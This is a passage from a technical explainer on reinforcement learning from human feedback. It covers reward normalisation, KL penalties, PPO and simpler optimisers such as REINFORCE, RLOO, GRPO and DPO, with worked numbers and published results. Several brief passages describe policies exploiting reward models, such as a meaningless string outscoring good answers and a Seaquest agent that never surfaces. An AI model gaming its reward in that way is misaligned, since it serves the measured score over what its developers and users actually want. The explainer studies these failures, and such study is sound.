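| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 0 | 0.05 | Allows the same training settings as the game's own reward |
| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | 0 over the labelled clips | 0.05, reset every 100,000 steps | Stable training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, text | 0 over the starting model's responses | 1 | Keeps the scale consistent during training |
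| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 0 over the human-written references | Unchanged | None |
| InstructGPT | 0 over the labellers' demonstrations | Unchanged | The loss does not depend on shifts |

The value of 0.05 for Atari suits the settings already in use for these games. Researchers clip the game's reward to between −1 and 1, and the reward is zero on most steps. For example, an agent that earns one point every 400 steps receives rewards with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus instead. The entropy bonus was 0.01 in Atari, so doubling every reward would have halved the bonus's relative weight.

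In the 2018 project, the reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, then trained on new labels and got a new shift and scale. This happened 500 times in a run of 50 million steps. The agent also learned from stored experience, but the software recalculated the rewards for each batch with the current reward model, so the rewards for old and new experience were always on the same scale.

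Ibarz and colleagues chose 0.05 by experiment and wrote that deep reinforcement learning is "very sensitive to the reward scale". They tried two algorithms that predict a distribution of future rewards, one of which they expected to reduce this sensitivity, but could not get either to train stably. Their method was also sensitive because one term in the agent's training pushed the estimated value of the demonstrator's action at least 1 above the values of other actions. If all rewards doubled, that fixed margin would count for half as much, and the agent would rely less on the demonstrations.

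Ziegler and colleagues measured the reward's mean and spread on responses from the starting model, which never changes. They needed a fixed reference because each retraining of the reward model began with a new random final layer. If they had used the current policy's responses instead, the scale could have drifted, because a policy often becomes less varied as it trains. If the spread of its scores fell from 1 to 0.5, restoring it to 1 would double every score and halve the effective strength of the KL penalty.

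From 2020, OpenAI shifted the scores without rescaling them, so they stayed in units of log-odds. Huang and colleagues reproduced the shift by scoring all the reference summaries and subtracting the mean from the final layer's bias. If the zero point is about the same for every prompt, a score of 1 then means that labellers would choose the response over an average reference summary with odds of roughly 2.7 to 1.

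There is little direct evidence for any of these rules. Christiano and colleagues did not include normalisation in their ablations, and Ibarz and colleagues give no results for other scales. The text projects did not report a comparison with unnormalised scores either.

### When a shift changes the best behaviour

Suppose an episode ends when a robot falls. One policy walks slowly for 1,000 steps and earns 0.2 per step, totalling 200. Another falls after 50 steps and earns 0.1 per step, totalling 5. Subtracting 0.3 from every step's reward changes the totals to −100 and −10, so the policy that falls early now scores higher. Adding a constant to every step's reward therefore favours longer episodes if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

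Normalising the reward to a mean of 0 could be harmful when episodes vary in length, because it makes the reward negative at many steps. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks. Robots received a penalty for falling and kept going, instead of the episode ending, and the Atari agent experienced its games as one continuous episode. They did this to hide information about the task from the agent. That concern is closely related to the effect of shifting the reward, because an agent that receives the same positive reward at every step can learn to stay alive without any labels.

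In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the value of every policy by c / (1 − 0.99) = 100c, so it does not change which policy is best.

Removing the ends of episodes created a new problem because the penalty for ending a game had to be the right size. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air. The program that labelled the clips treated the end of a game as a small loss, but an agent could gain more than that by staying underwater and shooting enemies for longer. The agent never learned to surface and scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the true reward.

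Ibarz and colleagues also point out that comparisons give little information about the size of a reward. A program that labels comparisons gives the same label for rewards of 10 and 11 as for rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if its training data also includes comparisons with rewards in between. Normalisation cannot correct this, because it multiplies every reward by the same number.

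The problem of a constant per step does not arise in text generation, because each response receives one score, whatever its length. Adding 5 to every score adds 5 to the average reward of every policy. An offset that differs between prompts also changes every policy's average reward by the same amount, since the policy does not choose its prompts. In the formula for the best penalised policy, the offset multiplies the weight of every possible response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

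This also depends on the discount factor of 1. If the text projects had used 0.99 per token, an added 5 would have been worth 3.93 at the end of a 24-token response but 3.09 after 48 tokens, so the shift would have favoured short responses.

Even a harmless shift in the reward can affect how smoothly training goes. In the 2019 code, the value network's output starts at zero, which is the right average prediction if the starting model's responses also average a reward of zero. Offsets between prompts are harder to handle. Until the value network has learned them, a poor response to a high-scoring prompt can look better than a good response to a low-scoring one. Some later algorithms compare each response only with others to the same prompt, which removes the offset.

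### A fixed penalty for unfinished text

A shift does matter when some rewards are fixed in advance. Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and to any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75. The penalty encouraged the policy to finish its text where the software would cut it off.

With normalisation, a reward of −1 places an unfinished response one standard deviation below the starting model's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the starting model's finished responses score even lower, so leaving those unfinished would raise the reward. Once the policy's responses average 2, a missing full stop lowers the reward by 3 points on average. Without normalisation, the effect of the −1 would depend on the raw scores. If finished responses averaged −5, the policy would get a higher average reward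 by never finishing.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 project used the same penalty for summaries without an end marker, and they included it in their reproduction. It had a second purpose there, because the reward model had learned to score text only at the end marker, so its output for an unfinished summary was meaningless.

But in that project, 0 was the average score for human-written references, and the starting model's summaries did not always score that high. In two examples from the reproduction, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave summaries from a small supervised model −3.4 and −4.0. A summary that ran on without an end marker would have scored 2.4 or 3 points higher. Two examples do not show how common this was, but they show that a penalty chosen for one zero point can act as a reward when the zero point changes.

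### Scale and the strength of the KL penalty

Doubling every score has the same effect on the best penalised policy as halving β. Suppose the starting model produces two responses equally often, their scores differ by 1, and β is 0.5. The best policy then produces the higher-scoring response e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other. If the scores double, the ratio rises to e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the probability of the higher-scoring response, out of the two, rises from 88% to 98%.

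When the scores are in log-odds and β is 1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by the odds that labellers prefer one to the other. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by the square of the labellers' odds, and with β at 0.05, the value OpenAI used for summaries in 2020, by their twentieth power. At 0.05, the policy almost always chooses the better response even when labellers only mildly prefer it, unless the starting model makes that response very improbable.

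In 2019, the unit of reward was instead one standard deviation of the starting model's scores. Comparing a coefficient from that year with a later one requires knowing the spread of each reward model's scores before normalisation.

In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence, which largely removes the dependence on the reward's scale. If all scores double, β eventually doubles too, and training settles on the same policy. The scale still affects how large the fixed score of −1 is relative to other scores, and it affects the early part of training, before β has adjusted.

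### Normalisation in the released 2019 code

Papers describe normalisation in a sentence or two, but the code contains several steps. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reconstructed them from the code that OpenAI released with the 2019 paper. Each reward passes through two stored numbers, a gain g and a bias b:

normalised score = g × raw score + b

The code first sets g to 1 and b to 0, samples prompts from the dataset and responses from the starting model, and measures the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores. It then sets

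g = 1 / standard deviation

b = −g × mean

If the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, g is 0.5 and b is −1.5, so a raw score of 3 becomes 0 and a raw score of 5 becomes 1.

The code does this before and after training the reward model. Before training, the final layer has random weights, so the first adjustment gives the scores a standard starting scale. Training then moves the scores towards the scale that best fits the labels, and the second adjustment returns them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

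The rewards change again during policy training. The code adds the KL penalty at each token to the score at the last token, then "whitens" these rewards within each minibatch, a group of responses used for one update:

whitened reward = (reward − mean) / standard deviation + mean

Normalising the reward sets its standard deviation to 1 but keeps its mean. Because the score and the penalty are already combined, this does not change their relative weight.

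Next, the code calculates the advantages, which measure how much better each token turned out than the value network predicted. It whitens these too, this time shifting their mean to 0. The size of a policy update therefore depends little on the overall size of the rewards, but the size of the score relative to the penalty still matters.

With these details, Hugging Face closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks. This is good evidence that the reconstruction is correct, but it does not show which steps were necessary, because Hugging Face did not remove them one at a time.

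Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening in their reproduction of the 2020 project. With whitening, the policies produced shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred them to the reference summaries less often. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference. The lower preference rate therefore seems to come mainly from the difference in length, as GPT-3.5 may have favoured longer summaries regardless of quality.

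The whitening formula may explain this, though the paper does not test that explanation. Suppose every summary has 50 tokens and scores 2, and the KL penalty is negligible. The mean reward per token is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Whitening turns the final reward of 2 into 7.04 and each of the 49 zeros into −0.10. If the code counts rewards only up to the end of the response, a summary with the same score but 10 fewer tokens earns about 1 point more, or about 0.29 in the original units.

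Keeping the mean does not prevent this, because the formula still adds a constant to every token. The effect resembles the problem with robots that can end an episode by falling. The constant could not affect length in the 2019 style tasks, where the policy always wrote 24 tokens, but it could in the 2020 task, where the policy determined when the text ended.

### Bounded and reference-centred rewards

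Shifting and rescaling keep the relative sizes of all score gaps. Some later methods change them, so that a response gains little from an extremely high score. One approach, from 2024, first subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and then takes the logarithm of the sigmoid:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference))

If the reward model is accurate, this is the logarithm of the probability that labellers prefer the response to the reference. Leaving out the logarithm gives the probability itself, which lies between 0 and 1.

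| Score above the reference | Sigmoid | Logarithm of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | −6.00 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 |

Both the plain sigmoid and its logarithm give the policy little reason to raise a score from 2 to 6. But raising a score from −6 to −2 adds 3.9 to the logarithm and only 0.12 to the plain sigmoid, so the logarithm gives a much stronger incentive to improve the worst responses.

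The zero point now matters because the curve flattens on one or both sides of it. A single shift for the whole dataset is not enough. If one prompt has an offset c(x) of 5, even an average response to it gets a sigmoid of 0.993, and the policy can gain almost no reward by improving. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt removes the offset, since both scores include c(x).

Flattening high scores also limits over-optimisation. Suppose a sensible response scores the same as the reference, a better one scores 2 points more, and a meaningless string scores 8 points more. With raw scores, the string's advantage is four times that of the better response. With the sigmoid, it is only 1.3 times as large, so the KL penalty can more easily outweigh it. However, the sigmoid does not correct the ranking, so the string still gets the highest reward. A bad response that the reward model overrates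 by only 2 points also gets the same reward as the better one.

The logarithm is also useful for combining rewards. Suppose separate reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness relative to a reference. One response gets 6 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another gets 1.5 for both. Adding the raw scores gives 4 and 3, which ranks the harmful response higher, but adding their log-sigmoids gives −2.13 and −0.40, which ranks the balanced one higher. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the two judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response beats the reference on both qualities.

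Not all current software transforms the scores in this way. TRL's *reward trainer*, part of an open-source library from Hugging Face, still uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a model that gives each response one score. A forum answer, *Reward Model reward value range*, lists separate options in the library for scaling scores, normalising them and whitening rewards. It also suggests an extra loss to keep scores centred, similar to the one Eisenstein and colleagues used for ensembles. If the divergence grows out of control or collapses, it suggests checking the reward scale against the penalty, then changing β or letting it adjust during training. A forum answer cannot show how common these problems are, but the advice follows from how β and the scores depend on each other.

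## The algorithm that trains the policy

The reward model, the penalty and normalisation together turn each piece of behaviour into a number. A reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy optimiser, then adjusts the policy to raise that number. The 2017 researchers used one optimiser for robots and another for Atari games. OpenAI's text projects all used a third, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which many developers have since replaced with simpler methods.

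### Policy gradients, baselines and value networks

A policy gradient method tries an action, observes the reward, and changes the action's probability accordingly. The simplest version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For a response y to a prompt x, it moves the policy's parameters by an amount proportional to

R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

Here R is the reward, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Averaged over many responses, these updates point in the direction that raises the expected reward, but individual updates can be very noisy.

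Suppose a policy chooses equally often between response A, which has a reward of 11, and response B, which has a reward of 10. A single parameter sets the log-odds of choosing A. When the policy samples A, the update raises the parameter by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. When it samples B, the update lowers the parameter by 10 × 0.5 = 5. The average change is +0.25, which correctly favours A, but each update is at least 20 times larger than the average, and half of them move the parameter in the wrong direction.

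Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. With a baseline of 10.5, A's reward becomes 0.5 and B's becomes −0.5. Sampling either action now raises the parameter by 0.25, because the update after sampling B makes B less likely. The noise disappears in this example, and the average update stays the same, as it does with any baseline that does not depend on which action the policy chose.

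In a long task, a good baseline depends on the situation. A robot about to fall will earn little whatever it does next, so a small reward from there may be a good result. A value network learns to predict the remaining reward from each situation. The advantage of an action is how much more reward followed it than the network predicted.

The value network's predictions can also replace part of the observed reward. Suppose the network predicts a final score of 0.8 before a certain token and 1.3 after it, and the finished response scores 2. The token's advantage is 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 if estimated from the network's next prediction, and 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 if estimated from the final score. The first estimate is less noisy because it leaves out the randomness of later tokens, but it is wrong whenever the network's predictions are wrong. A setting called λ blends the two estimates, from 0 (next prediction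 only) to 1 (final score only).

### TRPO for robots and A2C for Atari

For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). It looks for the policy that maximises

average of (new probability of the action / old probability) × advantage

while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed limit. The limit matters because the advantages come from the old policy's behaviour and say little about a very different policy. One oversized step can also leave a robot that only falls over, so its next batch of experience contains little to learn from.

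TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy from the one just before it, so many small steps can still take the policy any distance from where it began. The KL penalty in the text projects is instead always measured from the same starting model.

The Atari agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the policy is the actor and the value network is the critic. Sixteen copies of the game ran in parallel. After every five steps in each copy, the algorithm combined the rewards from those steps with the value network's prediction of reward for the rest of the game, updated both networks, and discarded the experience. Each update used 80 steps, so a run of 50 million steps contained about 625,000 updates. A2C has no explicit limit on how much an update can change the policy.

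The researchers wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm could optimise a learned reward. They preferred policy gradient methods because the reward model kept changing as labels arrived, and these methods had already worked with changing rewards. In adversarial imitation learning, for example, a network that scores the agent's behaviour trains alongside the agent.

The explanation is plausible because both algorithms learn from recent experience, so little of what they store goes out of date when the reward changes. The value network does go out of date, but it adapts as new rewards come in. The 2017 paper does not test this explanation, since none of its ablations replaces the optimiser.

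The researchers used standard settings for both algorithms, except for TRPO's entropy bonus. TRPO normally relies on its step limit to keep the policy exploring, but when the reward changes, the policy can get stuck in behaviour that the reward model no longer scores highly. The researchers therefore set the entropy bonus to 0.01 for most robots and 0.001 for a swimming robot.

### Deep Q-learning in 2018

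Ibarz and colleagues switched to deep Q-learning, which has no separate policy network. One network estimates the value of every action in the current situation, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards

reward + discount × highest estimated value at the next step

If the reward is 0.1, the discount 0.99 and the best value at the next step 2, the target is 2.08.

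The researchers chose a variant called deep Q-learning from demonstrations because it could use an expert's play. Q-learning can learn from actions that another player took, so the demonstrations went into the same store as the agent's own experience. When the store filled up, it dropped the agent's oldest experience but kept all the demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved play significantly. Demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

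A changing reward is potentially a bigger problem for Q-learning, because the stored experience includes some from long before the latest change. The researchers recalculated the stored rewards with the current reward model, and their agent beat pure imitation in most games, so a changing reward does not rule out Q-learning.

They also ran the 2017 method without demonstrations, using deep Q-learning as the optimiser, and their scores differed significantly from the 2017 scores. But they had also dropped the ensemble, so the difference does not show which optimiser is better.

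### How PPO trains a language model

John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO in July 2017, a month after Christiano and colleagues released their paper on human comparisons. Schulman had also led the work on TRPO. PPO replaces TRPO's limit with a simpler rule that needs only ordinary gradient steps. If f is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A is the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

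min(f × A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps f between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. InstructGPT set ε to 0.2. At that setting, suppose a token had a probability of 10% and turned out better than expected. PPO rewards raising the probability to 12%, but raising it further gains nothing from that sample. If the token turned out worse than expected, PPO rewards lowering the probability to 8% and no further. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the full gradient that corrects it.

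Clipping allows the optimiser to use the same batch several times, which saves time because a language model generates text slowly, one token at a time. On the first update, f is 1 for every token because the policy hasn't changed since it generated the text. On later updates, f shows how far the policy has changed.

In text generation, each token is an action. Every token's reward includes a KL penalty, the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score, and later rewards are not discounted. Suppose a three-token response scores 1.5, β is 0.05, and the log ratios of the policy's token probabilities to the starting model's are 0.4, −0.1 and 1.0. The rewards are then −0.02, 0.005 and 1.45. Adding up the rewards from each token to the end gives 1.435, 1.455 and 1.45.

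These totals are nearly identical, so the rewards alone hardly distinguish one token from another. The value network has to do that by learning which partial responses usually lead to high scores. Just before the last token, the network's prediction may still differ from the score. At the λ of 0.95 that Stiennon and colleagues used, only 9% of that difference counts toward the advantage of the first token in a 48-token summary. The early tokens' advantages therefore depend mostly on how the network's predictions changed from token to token.

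| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7 billion | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses written in training | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 for summaries, 1,024 for style | 256 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1, in eight parts |
| Value network | Shares the policy's parameters | Separate, same size as the policy | Separate, 6 billion parameters |

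During training, InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, or about eight per prompt. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, training for longer did not help.

None of the OpenAI text papers compares PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from researchers who had used it with a form of Q-learning, but did not test that algorithm. Unpublished trials may have justified the choice of PPO, or PPO may simply have been the algorithm OpenAI knew best.

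The reason given in 2017 also applies less to text. Ziegler's reward model changed 19 times during an online run, but from 2020 later reward models stayed fixed while the policy trained. Policy gradients still suit language models because a language model already gives a probability to every next token, so it can serve as the policy without modification. Q-learning would have to turn those probabilities into estimates of future reward.

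DeepMind instead used A2C to train its 2022 models GopherCite, which answers questions with supporting quotations, and Sparrow, which is a dialogue model. These projects show that an algorithm used in the 2017 Atari work can also train a large language model, but they don't show whether PPO would have done better.

### What OpenAI changed inside PPO

In 2019 the policy and the value network shared all their parameters except those in their output layers. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two networks because early updates to the value function could damage the pretrained policy. An untrained value function makes large errors, and when parameters are shared, correcting those errors also changes the layers that the policy uses to generate text.

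Training with separate networks reached a clearly higher reward than training with shared networks. The experiment measured the reward model's score, not human judgements, so it shows that separation helps the optimiser but not that it improves the summaries.

Separation also allowed the value network to be initialised from the reward model. Their tasks are related, since the reward model scores a finished summary and the value network predicts that score from an unfinished one. The disadvantage is that a separate value network takes more memory. Training the larger summariser involved four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value network. At 32-bit precision, their weights alone take about 107 gigabytes.

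InstructGPT kept the separate value network but fixed its size at 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the one with 175 billion. This made policies of different sizes easier to compare. The InstructGPT paper describes the task as a one-step environment, but the optimiser worked token by token.

Their main addition was to mix pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The policy maximised

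average of (score − KL penalty) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

Here γ is the weight on the pretraining text, not a discount factor. The second term is GPT-3's original training objective. For each group of responses, the software computed one gradient from PPO and another from samples of GPT-3's training data, multiplied the second by γ = 27.8, and added the two.

In tuning experiments, a suitable weight reversed the declines on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP with little loss of reward. The finished models still scored below GPT-3 on those two tests and on translation, although they beat it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Labellers' overall preferences changed little.

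Mixing in pretraining examples also made training more stable. Without them, the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter policies diverged whenever the learning rate exceeded about 8 × 10⁻⁶, while policies trained with the mixture were less sensitive to the learning rate. The team used eight pretraining examples for every response, which doubled the length of training. With four per response, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as the run went on. In preliminary tests, using 32 led to better human ratings but made training several times longer.

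### What reinforcement learning costs

In 2017, an Atari run took about a day on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days, even though a summary has at most 48 tokens and an Atari run has 50 million steps. The difference comes from the size of the networks. The comparison is rough because the GPUs were not the same.

Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but still less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining. Reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning 4.9, and pretraining 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second.

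### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, uses a reward model without training a policy, so it needs no value network, learning rate or updates. However, generating each answer takes n times as much computation, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its extra computation once, during training. The summariser wrote 1 million summaries during its PPO run. Best-of-64 sampling would generate that many in answering about 16,000 requests, though this comparison excludes the computation PPO uses for updates.

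Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods at equal average scores from the reward model. Labellers rated the summaries similar in quality, even though the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model. The paper reports this in one sentence, without figures.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found a clear difference. Each method started from a 175-billion-parameter model that imitated human demonstrations of web research.

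| Method | Preferred to the imitating model | Equivalent gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 0.32 |
| Best of 64 | 68% | 0.75 |

Combining the two gave little benefit over best-of-64 sampling alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their final system.

The WebGPT paper suggests several reasons why best-of-n sampling worked better than PPO. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards what it found. In this respect WebGPT resembles a control task, because a search or a click determines what the model sees next. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers from imitation-trained models and best-of-n sampling, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. Unlike best-of-n sampling, PPO also needs tuning. When the two methods are combined, best-of-n sampling has less to choose from because PPO makes the policy's answers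 less varied.

The systems being compared use very different amounts of computation per answer. Reinforcement learning did help when the model could write only one answer. To train the policy efficiently, the researchers followed each full browsing episode with 15 more in which the policy only wrote an answer from the same references, which roughly doubled what it learned per sample. They also warn that the comparison depends on the quality of the imitation model, because careful tuning of that model closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning.

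### Is PPO more than text needs?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that PPO solves problems that language models mostly don't have. A robot policy starts out random, so its rewards vary widely and a bad update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be less noisy, with less need for a value network or clipping.

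They first tested individual parts of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Rewards were highest with λ = 1, where the advantage uses the full observed reward, and fell at lower values, which rely more on the value network. PPO clipped its objective less than 5% of the time on average, evidently because the policy changed slowly, and removing clipping did no harm.

They then compared complete methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's response beat a reference response.

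| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient per token, without clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE on the whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Leave-one-out, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Leave-one-out, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

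The second method keeps a learned baseline for each token but removes most of PPO's other components. The paper reports that the method beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, but the gaps in its table of win rates are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points.

REINFORCE applied to the whole response did at least as well as PPO. It takes InstructGPT's one-step view literally by treating the response as a single action, and it uses a running average of past rewards as its baseline. Each chosen token fully determines the next state, and the reward model scores only the finished response. REINFORCE needs no value network, so training uses three large networks instead of four.

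The largest gap probably reflects one PPO run more than the algorithm itself. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for the leave-one-out method. Responses that short probably mean that training went wrong, and better settings might have prevented it. The smallest gap is also weak evidence, because differences of a few points may be due to chance. In one column, leave-one-out did 3.9 points better with two responses than with four, although more responses should reduce noise.

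The evidence that simpler methods can match PPO is stronger than the evidence that they beat it. Ahmadian and colleagues tested only models of about 7 billion parameters, used no human judges, and did not study over-optimisation. A method that raises the reward model's score more efficiently could also over-optimise sooner.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

The leave-one-out method (RLOO) samples several responses to a prompt and, for each one, uses the average reward of the others as the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also replaces the value network with a group of responses. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table shows both methods for four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

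| Reward | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Group-standardised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1.34 |

The mean of the group is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.12, so the first standardised advantage is 1.5 / 1.12 = 1.34. Within this group, the two sets of advantages differ only in scale. A leave-one-out advantage equals the reward minus the group's mean, multiplied by k / (k − 1), here 4/3. Both methods also remove any constant that the reward model adds to the score of every response to a prompt.

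The two methods weight prompts differently. Suppose the rewards for another prompt are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The leave-one-out advantages shrink by a factor of ten, to 0.2, 0.07, −0.07 and −0.2, but the standardised ones are again 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. GRPO therefore updates the policy as strongly on near-ties as on clear differences. A gap of 0.1 in log-odds means labellers would prefer the higher-scoring response only 52.5% of the time, and gaps this small may be mostly error in the reward model.

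Zichen Liu and colleagues criticised this division in 2025, in work on training models to reason. When a program marks answers right or wrong, dividing by the spread shifts training towards very easy and very hard prompts, because the spread is smallest for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. Suppose the policy answers one prompt correctly in one of eight attempts and another in four of eight. Ignoring signs, the harder prompt's advantages add up to 44% of the other prompt's without the division and 66% with it.

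They also objected that GRPO averages the objective over the tokens of each response. It therefore penalizes each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which does little to discourage long wrong answers.

Dividing by the spread is useful because the size of the updates no longer depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. But the original version of GRPO adds the KL penalty separately, after this division. For a prompt with a spread of 0.1, the division multiplies the reward's influence by ten and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the same β constrains the policy less on prompts where the scores differ little between responses.

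Another alternative is to sample several responses, keep the one with the highest score and train the policy to imitate it. Ahmadian and colleagues tested one such method, RAFT. With the same number of samples, leave-one-out did better than RAFT in every comparison, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. RAFT doesn't use the responses it discards for training, and an error in the reward model can change which response the policy imitates. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell much further than leave-one-out's.

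### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(m), where m is the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response. It scores each response as β log(π / ρ), using only the probabilities π and ρ that the policy and the starting model, respectively, give that response.

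Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training multiplies the preferred response's probability by e² and divides the rejected one's by e. Then m is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, the predicted preference is 57.4%, and the loss is 0.554. The loss would be the same if training divided the preferred response's probability by e and the rejected one's by e⁴. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making both responses less probable, which shifts probability to other text that labellers may never have seen.

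DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute because it doesn't need a value network and the policy doesn't generate responses during training. But the policy learns only from a fixed set of responses, often generated by other models, so DPO shares the weakness of collecting all the labels before training begins. PPO can at least use the reward model to score the policy's new responses.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence for PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, then tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher overall average on every dataset, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points.

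| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

Models trained with PPO more often worked through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning. The preference data mattered far more than the algorithm. When all models were trained with DPO, the overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the preference dataset.

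Better reward models also helped PPO only slightly. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the gain from best-of-n sampling from 5.8 to 10.3 points. After PPO, the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the benefit in mathematics.

These results favour training on the policy's own responses, but they don't show that PPO needs its value network or clipping, because Ivison and colleagues did not test REINFORCE or RLOO. In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO beat PPO on both dialogue tasks, by 9.8 and 29.9 points, but RLOO with four responses beat DPO on all three tasks. The two studies' PPO results conflict, probably because the dialogue runs in the second went badly. In both studies, the best method learns from responses the policy generates during training.

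### Published recipes

Recent open recipes often combine several of these methods. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes repeated rounds of training. In each round, Meta used a reward model to select the best of several responses for supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO. Meta trained the reward model but did not use it for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. It checked answers to mathematics and coding problems with rules, and in the last stage it used reward models trained on preferences to score responses to more general requests. Alibaba also used GRPO to train reasoning in Qwen3, according to its 2025 report. For Olmo 3, released later that year, the Allen Institute for AI used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a modified GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

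Sampling a group of responses to each problem suits this kind of training because it gives an easy baseline when a program can check answers with almost no compute. It also avoids the need for a value network, which has difficulty predicting the result of a long chain of reasoning from the first few hundred tokens. The developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their optimisers, so these recipes may not represent what they use.
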